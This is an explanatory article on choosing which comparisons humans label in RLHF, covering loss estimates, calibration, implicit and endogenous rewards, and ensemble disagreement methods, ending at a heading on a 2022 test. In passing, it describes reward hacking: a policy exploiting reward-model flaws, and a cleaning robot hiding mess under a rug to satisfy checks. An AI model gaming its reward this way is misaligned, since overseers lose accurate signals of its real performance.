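# Using a Model's Own Loss Estimates to Choose What Humans Label in RLHF

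## Background: human comparisons, reward models and the cost of a label

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a machine learning system towards goals that nobody knows how to write as a formula. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function, which scores each thing the system does, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In RLHF, people judge samples of the system's behaviour, and the training procedure infers a reward from their judgements. The idea comes from preference-based reinforcement learning, which two groups proposed independently in 2011, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023). Researchers have since applied RLHF to robots and video games, but its best-known use is in chatbots, where it makes a language model's answers more helpful.

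Human judgements are the expensive part, because a person has to read and think to make each one, while a language model can write new answers cheaply. Some judgements add little because the system would have predicted them correctly anyway. A long-standing proposal in machine learning is to have a model estimate how wrong its prediction for each item is likely to be before anyone judges it, and to have people judge the items with high estimates.

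### The training loop

Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which a language model learns to imitate answers written by people. The RLHF loop then starts with a prompt. The model being trained, called the policy, writes two answers, or other models supply them, and a person picks the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from a public dataset. Asked who the South African president is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking recent sources. The person preferred the second answer. The prompt with its two answers is called a query, and the person's choice is the label.

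Comparisons have a practical advantage over written answers because, as Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, it is far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. But they provide a weaker signal, because the chosen answer is only better than the other, and both may be wrong.

Next, the developers train a reward model on the collected labels. They take a pretrained language model, remove the final layer that predicts the next word, and put in its place a layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and an answer. Training adjusts this model until the answers that people chose tend to score higher than the answers they rejected. (Some methods skip this step and read an "implicit reward" off the policy's own probabilities.)

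The last step is to update the policy. A reinforcement learning algorithm raises the probability of answers that the reward model scores highly, after subtracting from the score a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from a reference model, usually the supervised fine-tuned model. Liu and colleagues explain that without this penalty, the policy may exploit flaws in the reward model to raise its score without improving its answers.

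The updated policy then writes new answers, and the loop can start again. This repetition affects the cost of labelling because labels become less useful as the policy changes. Comparisons are most useful when they concern answers from the current family of models. Lambert notes that Meta collected the data for its Llama 2 model in 14 stages.

### The loss on one comparison

To train the reward model, developers need a formula that turns two scores into a prediction about a human choice. Nearly all of them use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write r(A) and r(B) for the rewards of the two answers. The probability that a person prefers A is the logistic function of the difference:

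P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, and a reward 2.2 higher for A gives 0.9. Adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change the probability, so comparisons can reveal only the differences between rewards, and a single reward value has no meaning by itself.

The loss on one comparison is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the answer the person chose. If the model gives answer A a probability of 0.9, the loss is −ln 0.9, or about 0.105, when the person picks A, and −ln 0.1, or about 2.303, when the person picks B. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average loss over all the labelled comparisons, which is the same as making the observed choices as probable as possible.

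Nobody can compute this loss before the label arrives, because the person's choice is one of its inputs. There are two possible values, and until someone answers the query it is open which of them applies. But the model does supply a probability for each outcome, and with p as its probability for A, the average of the two losses, each weighted by its probability, is

expected loss = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

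This is the entropy of the prediction, a standard measure of how uncertain a probability distribution is. Computing it requires no label. It is also the simplest example of a loss estimate, which is a model's prediction of how large its error on an item will be.

| Reward lead of A | Probability for A | Loss if the person picks A | Loss if the person picks B | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
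| 0 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.85 | 0.7 | 0.357 | 1.204 | 0.611 |
| 2.20 | 0.9 | 0.105 | 2.303 | 0.325 |
| 4.60 | 0.99 | 0.010 | 4.605 | 0.056 |

The weights in that average are the model's own probabilities, so the estimate is right only if the model is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often people pick each answer. If it is calibrated, then among all the comparisons where it gives one answer a probability of 0.9, people pick that answer nine times in ten. If people instead pick it only six times in ten, the model is overconfident, and its true average loss on those comparisons is 0.6 × 0.105 + 0.4 × 2.303, or about 0.98, three times the estimate of 0.325. An underconfident model overestimates its loss, which wastes labels but doesn't hide comparisons where the loss is high.

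When the model predicts a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.693 whichever response the person chooses, so poor calibration cannot make the loss estimate wrong. It can make the estimate wrong when the model is confident, and selection based on the estimate would leave those comparisons unlabelled by people. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an influential list of research problems, gives a practical example of misplaced confidence in which a speech recogniser trained on clean recordings performs very poorly on noisy speech, yet is often highly confident in its mistakes.

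### Two kinds of uncertainty

A predicted probability of 0.5, even if perfectly calibrated, does not show whether more information would improve the prediction. A fair coin has even odds of landing heads, and a record of a thousand earlier tosses would not improve the forecast of the next one. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the outcome itself. Someone who has never been to a shop might also put even odds on whether it opens on Sundays, but reading the sign on the door would settle it. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of information. The entropy is 0.693 nats in both cases, but only the shop's hours are worth asking about.

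Human preference labels are quite noisy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that people make these judgements under particular instructions and time pressure, from within a culture, and that two reasonable annotators may disagree. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) cites a 63% agreement rate between annotators for the helpfulness comparisons that Anthropic collected in 2022, where chance would give 50%. When two members of the paper's own team labelled the same 50 comparisons for each task, they agreed on 80% for helpfulness and 60% for summaries.

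Disagreement between people limits how much a reward model can learn. If 63% is the rate at which two people drawn at random agree, even a model that predicted the split of opinion on every comparison exactly would have an average loss of roughly 0.51 to 0.56, depending on whether disagreement is concentrated on some of the comparisons or spread evenly. A model that always answered 0.5 would have a loss of 0.693. Most of the loss on such data is therefore noise that more labels cannot remove, at least for a model that sees only the text and does not know who is judging.

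*Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a Stanford course, separates the two formally. It takes the entropy of the model's prediction and subtracts the entropy that would remain, on average, if the true reward function were known. The difference is zero for the coin, where the remainder equals the total, and large for the shop, where the remainder is close to zero. By this measure, the best query is one the model is uncertain about but a person can answer clearly. Estimating the remainder takes more than a single probability, so researchers often train several models (an ensemble).

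### What a label costs

Published prices differ by more than a factor of ten. Banerjee and colleagues use figures from an earlier project that paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 for roughly 39,000 to 45,000 samples, or between $1.30 and $1.55 each for labour alone. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper on a family of reward models, puts the cost of a pair at $0.10 to $0.70. Its team of fewer than 20 annotators took ten seconds to five minutes per comparison and completed about 2,000 to 3,000 a week. Commercial suppliers work on a larger scale. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000, delivered over six weeks, as a smaller one.

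Labelling bills are high because RLHF uses so many comparisons. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a conventional RLHF baseline on 200,000 comparisons, with a large reward model simulating the human labellers. Human labels at $1.30 each would have cost $260,000, and a team working at the pace of the Skywork annotators would have taken 67 to 100 weeks to supply them.

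Developers can also have a language model label the comparisons, producing what are called pseudo-labels. Banerjee and colleagues put the cost of a synthetic comparison, including the text of the conversation, at one to two cents, and compared synthetic and human data at equal budgets. The synthetic data did at least as well as the human data at every budget up to $1,000. Human data overtook it only at $13,000, and only on helpfulness for two of the three models they trained. On summaries, human data never overtook synthetic data. Another language model scored the results, which may favor the synthetic data, although this judge agreed with the two human raters about as often as they agreed with each other.

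That result weakens the case for buying human labels in bulk more than the case for buying a few carefully. Most of the gains from synthetic data came within the first few hundred dollars of spending, and then they stopped. The team attributes this to the quality of the data, not the budget. If a human label costs around a hundred times as much as a machine label, it makes sense to buy one where the machine label would probably be wrong.

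### From random samples to chosen questions

Active learning is the study of such choices. Settles's *Active Learning* defines the field's goal as minimising the cost of labels by interacting selectively with their source. It contrasts this with the "passive" approach, in which researchers label a large random sample before any learning begins. Random choice remains the baseline, so an active method saves labels only if it reaches the same performance with fewer labels than a random sample would need.

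In RLHF, developers have a pool of unlabelled pairs and a label budget, which is the number of human labels they can afford. An acquisition rule uses the model's estimates to choose which pairs to send to human labellers.

One of the oldest rules for choosing what to label is uncertainty sampling, which David Lewis and William Gale introduced for text classification in 1994. The learner asks about the items whose labels it is least sure of. With two possible answers, these are the items with probabilities nearest 0.5, which have the highest expected loss. Statistics offers some support for the rule. In the simplest two-answer models, the information one answer gives about an unknown parameter is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of one of the answers. This is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and only 0.09 when p is 0.9. In a teaching example from Settles, reproduced in Gondara's slides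 *Active Learning*, the task is to sort documents about baseball from documents about hockey, and uncertainty sampling gives higher accuracy than random choice. Sports articles mostly have a right answer, but people often disagree about chatbot replies, so there the same rule will spend part of the budget on comparisons whose labels are close to random.

Query by committee, which Seung and colleagues proposed in 1992, tries to find items that the existing labels leave undecided. In the original version, as Ko (2016) summarises it in *Active Learning*, the learner draws two hypotheses at random from all those that fit the labels collected so far, and queries an item when the two disagree about it. Because both hypotheses fit the existing labels, only a new label could settle the disagreement. Later researchers used larger committees and finer measures of disagreement, such as the entropy of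 the members' votes.

These methods were developed for classifiers, which sort fixed items into categories. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* extended the idea to agents that act. Its example is a cleaning robot whose real objective is how satisfied a user would be after inspecting the office in detail. Users don't have time to do that after every cleaning, so training has to rely on signals that are easier to check, such as visible dirt, and a robot can satisfy those by hiding the mess under a rug. The paper suggested semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent sees its true reward on only a small fraction of episodes but is judged on its performance in all of them. Kaufmann and colleagues trace this setting to an essay by Paul Christiano from the same year as *Concrete Problems*.

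In one variant, the episodes with visible rewards are chosen at random. In the variant the paper described as the most interesting, the agent can request the reward wherever it would be most useful for learning, but must limit its requests. The paper proposed starting with simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole, with the reward visible on a random 10% of episodes. It proposed moving on to Atari games, where an agent might work out the scoring from a few well-chosen requests, for instance about the frames in which an enemy ship blows up. The paper said little about how an agent should rank its possible requests, but suggested that it could learn to identify "salient" events and ask about those.

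## Reading a loss or utility estimate from a single model

Developers who have a policy and a reward model can read several estimates from them without further training. Some measure uncertainty directly, like the expected loss in the table above. Others are utilities, which score how good an answer is, and the difference between two utilities gives an expected loss just as a difference in rewards does. The estimates differ in how much compute they take, and differ more in how closely they relate to the question a labeller answers.

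### Entropy, sampled answers and agreement

The entropy of a reward model's predicted choice takes little compute, because the model reads each of the two answers once and generates nothing. This entropy measures uncertainty about the labeller's choice itself, since the reward model learned from such choices, but the estimate is only as good as the reward model. In *RMGAP* (2026), Zhou and Li tested 24 reward model set-ups on prompts that call for a particular style, such as a precise legal definition of armed robbery or an explanation of it for teenagers at a safety workshop. The best one chose the fitting answer in 69.97% of pairs, where chance gives 50%. Accuracy doesn't show whether a model is calibrated, but a calibrated model that is right 70% of the time must have an average expected loss between about 0.42 and 0.61. A lower average on such prompts would suggest overconfidence.

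A second estimate comes from the policy. A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns each token a probability. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole answer. Developers can estimate the entropy of the policy's answers to a prompt by sampling several answers and averaging the negative logarithms of their probabilities. The model already computes these probabilities as it writes, but generating each sample takes far more computation than reading an existing answer.

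This entropy measures variety of wording as well as doubt about content. If a policy always gives the same correct fact but spreads its probability evenly over four phrasings, its answer entropy is ln 4, or 1.386. A policy that splits its probability evenly between two names, one of them wrong, with one phrasing for each, has an entropy of only ln 2, or 0.693. Length also distorts the figure, since each additional token adds to the total. *LC-ERD* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a method for training reasoning models on their own output, therefore averages the log-probability over the tokens of a solution before turning it into a confidence weight.

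Agreement among repeated answers, or self-consistency, avoids the problem of wording when a question has a short final answer. Developers sample K answers, extract the final result from each, and use the share that gives the most common result as the estimate. If eight of ten answers agree, the estimate is 0.8, with a standard error of about 0.13, so ten samples are barely enough to distinguish a prompt with a true rate of 0.7 from one with 0.9. The computation grows in proportion to K, and Chen and colleagues name this sampling as the main computational burden of their own method. For open-ended replies, another model usually has to judge whether two replies mean the same thing.

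Agreement measures how stable an answer is, so a model that has learned a common error will repeat it every time and score 1.0. Partly for this reason, Chen and colleagues don't rely on agreement alone. They first discard the sampled solutions that fail a check on the final result, then build their consensus from the rest. Chatbot replies usually have no such check.

Both estimates also describe a prompt rather than a pair of responses. They can identify prompts that the policy answers inconsistently, such as a request for a poem, but they do not show which of two poems a reader would prefer.

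### Stated confidence

Developers can also ask a model for an estimate directly, either by having it write a number or by asking a yes-or-no question and reading the probability of the token "Yes". Either way, the model only has to read the material and produce a few tokens at most. Its training and the wording of the question both shape the judgement it gives.

The two ways of asking give very different results. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested both in *Generalist Reward Models* with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. They used RM-Bench, a collection of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. The model's probability of saying "Yes" when asked whether an answer was good ranked 64.6% of the pairs correctly, while its written scores from 1 to 10 ranked 44.2% correctly. Zhou and Li found a similar gap with the same model on their own benchmark, 66.8% against 43.8%.

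Ties probably explain much of why some results fall below 50%, the rate expected from guessing. Zhou and Li count a tie as a miss, and coarse scores often tie. A tie shows that the model can't separate a pair, but it doesn't rank that pair against other tied pairs. Someone with a limited label budget needs that ranking, and the token probability can provide it. These experiments tested only ranking, not calibration, which training on labelled examples can improve.

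### The implicit reward

The policy's probabilities contain a utility of a more principled kind. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived it from the ordinary RLHF objective, in which a coefficient β sets the size of the penalty for drifting from the reference model. Write r for the reward, x for the prompt, y for an answer, π for the policy and π_ref for the reference model. For any reward, the policy that does best on this objective is

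π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

So the best policy takes the reference model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward, and divides by Z(x) to make the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β ln Z(x)

Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, so it is infeasible to compute. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry model, which uses the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. The remaining term in each reward, β times the log ratio of policy to reference probability, is the implicit reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO) puts this term into the usual loss on human comparisons and trains the policy directly on that loss, with no separate reward model.

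This example uses β = 0.1 and two answers, A and B. The reference model assigns A a log-probability of −60 and the policy assigns it −55, a log ratio of +5. For B, the reference model assigns −45 and the policy −47, a log ratio of −2. The implicit rewards are 0.5 and −0.2, so A leads by a margin of 0.7. The predicted probability that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.7)), or 0.668, and the expected loss is about 0.636. The pair is nearly as uncertain as a coin toss, even though A is about 150 times more probable under the policy than under the reference model.

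The calculation takes four forward passes, one for each answer through each of the two models. The answers already exist, so neither model has to generate text, and each pass processes all the tokens of an answer at once. An answer's implicit reward is β times the sum, over its tokens, of the difference between the two models' log-probabilities.

The coefficient β has a large effect on the result. With the same log ratios, β = 0.5 would give a margin of 3.5 and an expected loss of 0.13, while β = 0.03 would give an expected loss of 0.69. The derivation requires the β used to train the policy, but it assumes the policy has reached the optimum, and real training stops short of that. Implicit rewards also aren't comparable across prompts, because the missing term β ln Z(x) differs from one prompt to the next.

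The implicit reward can rank answers differently from the policy's probability. In the example, the implicit reward favours A, but the policy still gives B about 3,000 times the probability it gives A, because B started so far ahead in the reference model. Such cases are common. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) reported that most of the leading preference-tuned models of the time gave the preferred answer the higher probability in less than 60% of comparisons on common datasets. It attributed this to the DPO objective, which is poorly suited to correcting even mild ranking errors in the reference model. When the reference model is unavailable, *Reward Auditor* (2025) sets the reference probability to 1 for every answer, so the score depends only on the policy's own probability. This would reverse the ranking in the example.

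There is evidence that the ratio works as intended. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) reports a strong linear correlation between implicit rewards and the scores of an explicit reward model. It uses the implicit reward to steer small models towards better answers, then trains larger models on those answers. The correlation is weaker evidence that the ratio can help choose queries, because it can be high when both scores separate good answers from terrible ones, even if they disagree on close pairs, which are often the ones people need to judge.

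### The endogenous reward

DPO provides an implicit reward only after a model has been trained on a set of comparisons. Li and colleagues argue that any language model trained to predict the next token already contains a reward, which they call the endogenous reward, even without preference training.

Their argument uses inverse reinforcement learning, which starts from an expert's behaviour and works back to a reward that would make the behaviour optimal. Each token counts as an action, and the text so far is the state. The soft Q-function, Q(s, a), is the reward for writing token a after text s, plus the most that the writer can still earn afterwards, with a bonus for keeping the choices varied. An expert who is optimal in this sense picks tokens with probability

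π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a)/α) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)/α)

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens and α controls the randomness. A language model computes its probabilities by the same formula, from raw scores known as logits. Next-token training adjusts the logits to make the training text as probable as possible. One established method of inverse reinforcement learning looks for the Q-function that does exactly this with the expert's behaviour. The logits of a trained model therefore solve that problem, and Li and colleagues read them as Q-values. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had drawn a similar connection at Google DeepMind, where they recast the method as next-token training with an extra regularising term.

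To recover the reward for one token, take its Q-value and subtract the value of the state that it leads to, V(s′) = α ln Σ exp(Q(s′, a′)/α). Over a whole answer, the values of the intermediate states cancel one after another, and the total is

r(x, y) = α ln π(y|x) + V(x)

V(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels within a pair just as Z(x) did. When comparing two answers, the endogenous reward of a complete answer therefore reduces to its log-probability, which is the implicit reward without a reference model. For the example policy with α = 1, the endogenous reward favors B by 8 and gives an expected loss of about 0.003, while the implicit reward slightly favored A and gave an expected loss of 0.636. At most one of these estimates can be a good guide to whether a person should look at the pair.

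This estimate depends on the assumption that the training text is a near-optimal demonstration of the reward one wants to recover. Prediction training produces logits from any text, but they reveal what people value only if the writers were pursuing it almost as well as possible. Much of the text on the internet doesn't meet that standard. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people hold. A useful model should know about the misconception, but it shouldn't assert it in half of its replies. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same link between policy and Q-function, but describes it as a feature of an idealised setting and offers it as motivation, not proof.

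Even perfect demonstrations would not fully determine the reward, because several reward functions can explain the same optimal behaviour. Ng and Russell showed this in 2000, as *A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) recounts. Li and colleagues accept this and do not claim to recover the true reward. They prove that the error in the predicted choice is at most αHε/2, where H is the length of the answer in tokens and ε is the largest gap, at any token, between the log-probabilities of the model and the ideal expert. With α = 1, a gap of 0.01 and an answer of 200 tokens, the bound is 1, which every prediction satisfies. The theorem is therefore useful for short answers and very accurate models, but gives little assurance about a long chatbot reply.

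The experiments are more encouraging than the bound. On RM-Bench, with the same Qwen model as before, the endogenous reward ranked 70.2% of pairs correctly, compared with 64.6% for the probability of "Yes". This was about the same as the best explicit reward model in the comparison, which scored 70.1%. Accuracy varied widely by domain, from 91.2% on safety and 84.7% on chat to 56.7% on maths and 53.2% on code. On the pairs that RM-Bench classes as hard, the endogenous reward scored 49.4%, while the probability of "Yes" scored 57.8%.

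The score in these experiments also differed slightly from the one in the theory. Li and colleagues gave each token 7% less weight than the one before, down to a floor of 3% of the first token's weight, reached by about the fiftieth token. The opening of an answer therefore counts for much more than the rest, and the values of intermediate states no longer cancel. They used different settings for their other benchmarks. Zhou and Li, one of whom also co-wrote the endogenous reward paper, later found the order reversed on their style benchmark, where the endogenous reward scored 61.3% and the probability of "Yes" scored 66.8%. So it isn't clear that the endogenous reward is better than asking the model directly.

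### Implicit and explicit reward models compared

An implicit reward model and an explicit one can start from the same language model and learn from the same comparisons with the same loss. They differ in how they score an answer. The explicit model passes its internal representation of the whole answer through one added layer, while the implicit model computes the score from the probabilities of the answer's tokens.

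*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) found that the choice between an explicit and an implicit reward model matters when the data change. On test data from the same source as the training data, the explicit model was more accurate in 52% of experiments, or about half. On data from other sources, it was more accurate in over 90% of cases, and the implicit models lost 3% of accuracy on average and 7% at most. The explicit model's labels also gave better training results. After two further rounds of DPO, a 2-billion-parameter model had a win rate against GPT-4 of 13.9% with those labels and 11.1% with the implicit model's.

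Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, looked for the cause. They trained both kinds from six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, with three random seeds each. They trained one set on UltraFeedback, a general chat dataset, and another on RewardMATH, a dataset of maths solutions. They then tested the models on new examples from the same dataset, on answers with similar content in different words, and on other domains. For the chat models, the second test used the UltraFeedback test answers, which GPT-4.1 had paraphrased or translated into French or Spanish.

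| Training data | Test data | Explicit accuracy | Implicit accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same dataset | 0.752 | 0.646 |
| UltraFeedback | Different wording | 0.665 | 0.602 |
| UltraFeedback | Different domain | 0.621 | 0.720 |
| RewardMATH | Same dataset | 0.971 | 0.972 |
| RewardMATH | Different wording | 0.988 | 0.515 |
| RewardMATH | Different domain | 0.505 | 0.517 |

The implicit models did worse when the wording changed, and the maths-trained ones fell from near perfection to chance. But they didn't do worse in a new domain. After training on chat, they were ten percentage points better than the explicit models on maths and code. So the paper's title is a little too broad, because the result is about sensitivity to wording.

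Razin and colleagues explain this by working out how one training step on a labelled comparison changes the score of another answer. In an explicit model, the score rises if the internal representation of that answer is closer to that of the chosen answer than to that of the rejected one. These representations capture meaning, so the score of a paraphrase of the chosen answer rises too. In an implicit model, the change also depends on which tokens the answers share. The effect is similar where the tokens match but can be the opposite where they differ, because the probabilities at each position have to add up to one. For example, making "Yes" more probable as an opening takes probability away from "Certainly". A step that trains an implicit model to favour an answer can therefore lower its score for a paraphrase of that answer.

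In a small experiment, researchers took statements from an existing dataset, wrote four replies that agree and four that disagree, and trained explicit and implicit models to prefer agreement. Both were perfect on the original replies. On paraphrased replies, the explicit models were still perfect, but the implicit models were right about 2% of the time, which means they had the order backwards almost every time. This is a bad error for anyone who relies on loss estimates, because a reversed ranking with a wide margin has a low expected loss.

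Others had suggested that implicit models lag behind explicit ones because they must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. The team tested this with routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start, which are much harder to find than to check. On new networks, the implicit model told valid routes from invalid ones with 99.3% accuracy, slightly ahead of the explicit model's 98.0%, although it could not produce a single valid route. Removing the reference model also didn't close the gap between implicit and explicit models.

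The calculation behind the explanation holds the internal representations fixed, and the formal proof of failure covers only one-token answers. However, the experiments trained all the parameters on answers of ordinary length, and their results matched the theory. The same conclusions held for models trained to give the probability of "Yes" as their score. More recent models show a gap in the same direction. Zhou and Li measured 62.7% for an explicit reward model from the Tulu 3 family and 55.4% for the implicit reward of its DPO-trained counterpart.

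### Built-in utilities and human preference

An implicit reward reflects human preferences to the extent that people supplied the comparisons it was learned from, and for many public models they didn't. The preferences in UltraFeedback, which much of this research uses, come from GPT-4, so an implicit reward learned from them estimates what GPT-4 would choose. It may predict GPT-4's choices quite accurately and still be a poor estimate of how often a person would disagree.

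The endogenous reward is less closely connected to preference, because it reflects what tends to be written after a given prompt. Chen and colleagues call the result "mimetic bias", meaning that the score tracks how likely a chain of reasoning is as text, not whether it is sound. The score also changes with the instructions. When Li and colleagues gave their model an academic instruction, its endogenous reward picked the preferred answer in 76.9% of pairs from an academic dataset, compared with 30.4% of the same pairs under an instruction about entertainment. They present this as an advantage, since developers can adapt the score to different users. But it also means that the model has no single utility to read off, so someone has to decide which people the instruction should describe before the score can be used in place of their judgement.

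A model also cannot improve this score by training on it repeatedly. Li and colleagues raised a maths model's average result on five benchmarks from 33.0% to 38.8% by training it on its own endogenous reward, but they prove that a second round would achieve nothing, because the new policy is already optimal for the reward one would extract from it. They warn that the process may amplify the original model's biases by rewarding false or harmful answers that match them. They propose using the endogenous reward for most of the training signal and adding occasional, high-quality human feedback as a correction.

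## Using disagreement between models to find what more labels could fix

A single model's entropy can be high either because people disagree on a question or because the model hasn't learned how they would answer. Comparing several reward models trained on the same labels can help distinguish the two cases. If the labels have shown that people split evenly on a kind of question, all the models should learn to predict 0.5 for it, but their predictions may differ if the labels don't show how people would answer. Query by committee uses this idea, and *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) turned it into a formula for the value of a label.

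### The information in a label

Houlsby and colleagues treat the model's parameters as unknown and keep a probability distribution over the values that fit the labels so far. The best query is the one whose answer is expected to reduce the entropy of that distribution the most. Calculating this directly requires updating the distribution once for each possible answer to each candidate query. With 90,000 pairs and two possible answers each, choosing one query would take 180,000 updates.

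They avoid this with a property of mutual information, which measures how much one unknown quantity reveals about another. Mutual information is symmetric, so what a label would reveal about the parameters equals what the parameters would reveal about the label. The second quantity requires only predictions. With K models, where p_k is the probability that model k gives to the first answer, p̄ is the average of these probabilities and H is the entropy, it is

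information = H(p̄) − (1/K) Σ H(p_k)

This is the subtraction described earlier, with the average of the members' entropies as the estimate of the noise that would remain. The method is called Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD). It applies to comparisons as well as ordinary classification, because predicting which of two items a person prefers is a yes-or-no classification of pairs.

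Here are the figures for four pairs of answers and an ensemble of four models.

| Pair | Members' probabilities | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Information | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 | 0.16 |
| C | 0.5, 0.5, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.611 | 0.509 | 0.102 | 0.04 |
| D | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 | 0 |

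Uncertainty sampling can't distinguish A from B, and it ranks A above C. The information measure ranks B first and C second, and gives no reason to label A or D.

Suppose a person labels pair B and prefers the first answer. Two members gave that outcome a probability of 0.9, and the other two gave it 0.1. If all four began with equal weight, Bayes' rule raises the combined weight of the two members that gave it 0.9 from 0.5 to 0.9, and the ensemble's prediction for the pair moves from 0.5 to 0.82. The entropy of the weights falls from 1.386 to 1.018, a drop of 0.368, which is the amount calculated from the formula before the label arrived. A label on pair A would leave the weights unchanged, because every member gave the outcome the same probability.

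Many researchers instead measure disagreement by the variance of the members' probabilities, which comes from a similar decomposition. The total variance of a yes-or-no label is p̄(1 − p̄), or 0.25 for both A and B. In B, 0.16 of this comes from disagreement between members and 0.09 from the label noise that each member predicts. In A, all of it comes from predicted label noise.

Variance and information usually select similar response pairs for labelling, but they differ when predictions are near 0 or 1. If two members predict 0.45 and 0.55, the variance is the same as if they predict 0.89 and 0.99. The information is about five times larger in the second case, because one member gives the less likely answer a probability of about one in nine and the other gives it one in a hundred.

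Both measures depend on the ensemble covering the range of models that fit the data, so how its members are made matters as much as the formula. Four reward models may all give a pair 0.5 because none of them has learned anything about it. The formula would then count this as noise and give the pair a value of zero. The measures also miss errors that all the models share, since the figures for pair D would be the same if nearly everyone preferred the other answer.

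### How the members are made

The most direct method is to fine-tune several complete reward models. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022), each model starts as a copy of the same pretrained language model, and training adjusts the whole network. The models differ partly because each has a new final layer that starts from different random weights.

A second source is bootstrapping, which gives each member a different sample of the data. Gleave and Irving randomly assign each comparison a weight of 2 or 0, separately for every member, so each member learns from about half the comparisons. Giving the members data with no overlap makes them more independent, but leaves each with fewer labels to learn from.

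Complete models are expensive, since five members need about five times the training and memory of one. A cheaper design shares a single language model, called the backbone, and gives each member only a small network on top of it, called a head. The backbone turns a prompt and an answer into an embedding, which is a list of numbers representing the text, and each head turns the embedding into a reward. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), ten linear heads on a frozen 2-billion-parameter model have only 20,480 trainable parameters between them. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) also freezes its backbone, and takes the standard deviation of the heads' rewards as the epistemic uncertainty. (Google DeepMind's experiments on saving labels use an epistemic neural network, a design from the same family.)

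Freezing the backbone also lets developers compute the embeddings once and store them. In *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024) could therefore build ensembles on models of up to 140 billion parameters with a single graphics processor. The drawback is that all the heads use the same embedding, so if it omits the difference between two answers, no head can recover it.

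*RewardUQ* (Yang, Stante and colleagues, 2026) compares four designs. One has 20 small heads on a frozen backbone, with a penalty that keeps each head near its own random starting point so that they don't all converge. Another has eight low-rank adapters, small sets of added weights that change the computation throughout the backbone. The adapters take more compute than the heads but let each ensemble member form its own embedding.

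The third design uses dropout, which switches off a random part of a network. Developers normally use dropout only during training, but leaving it on afterwards produces a slightly different prediction each time, as if from a different ensemble member. *RewardUQ* applies 20 random masks to a policy trained by DPO and calculates an implicit reward under each. This method requires training only one model, but the spread of the rewards depends partly on the dropout rate the developers choose.

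The fourth design, a Bayesian linear head, has no separate members. It multiplies the embedding z by a single list of weights and works out how precisely the labels determine those weights. The uncertainty of one answer's reward is

u = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z), where H = λI + Σ (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ

Here H is a matrix, not the entropy. The sum runs over the labelled comparisons, z⁺ and z⁻ are the embeddings of the chosen and rejected answers, I is the identity matrix, and λ sets how strongly we assume at the start that the weights are small. Uncertainty is high when an embedding points in a direction along which few labelled pairs differ. *RewardUQ* uses this simplified version to keep the computation manageable. In this version, swapping the chosen and rejected answers leaves H unchanged, so the uncertainty depends on which pairs people have labelled but not on which answer they preferred.

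In the Bradley–Terry model, adding the same constant to both answers' rewards doesn't change the predicted preference, so any design that measures the spread of rewards must account for that constant. If one ensemble member scores two answers 1 and 0 and another scores them 11 and 10, both predict a probability of 0.731 for the first answer, yet their rewards are ten points apart. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) corrects for this by adding a small penalty on the squared sum of each pair's rewards, which pulls every member's scores towards zero. *RewardUQ* uses the same penalty for its ensembles and warns that developers often overlook it. Comparing the members' probabilities avoids the problem because the constant cancels.

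### The 2022 test on summaries

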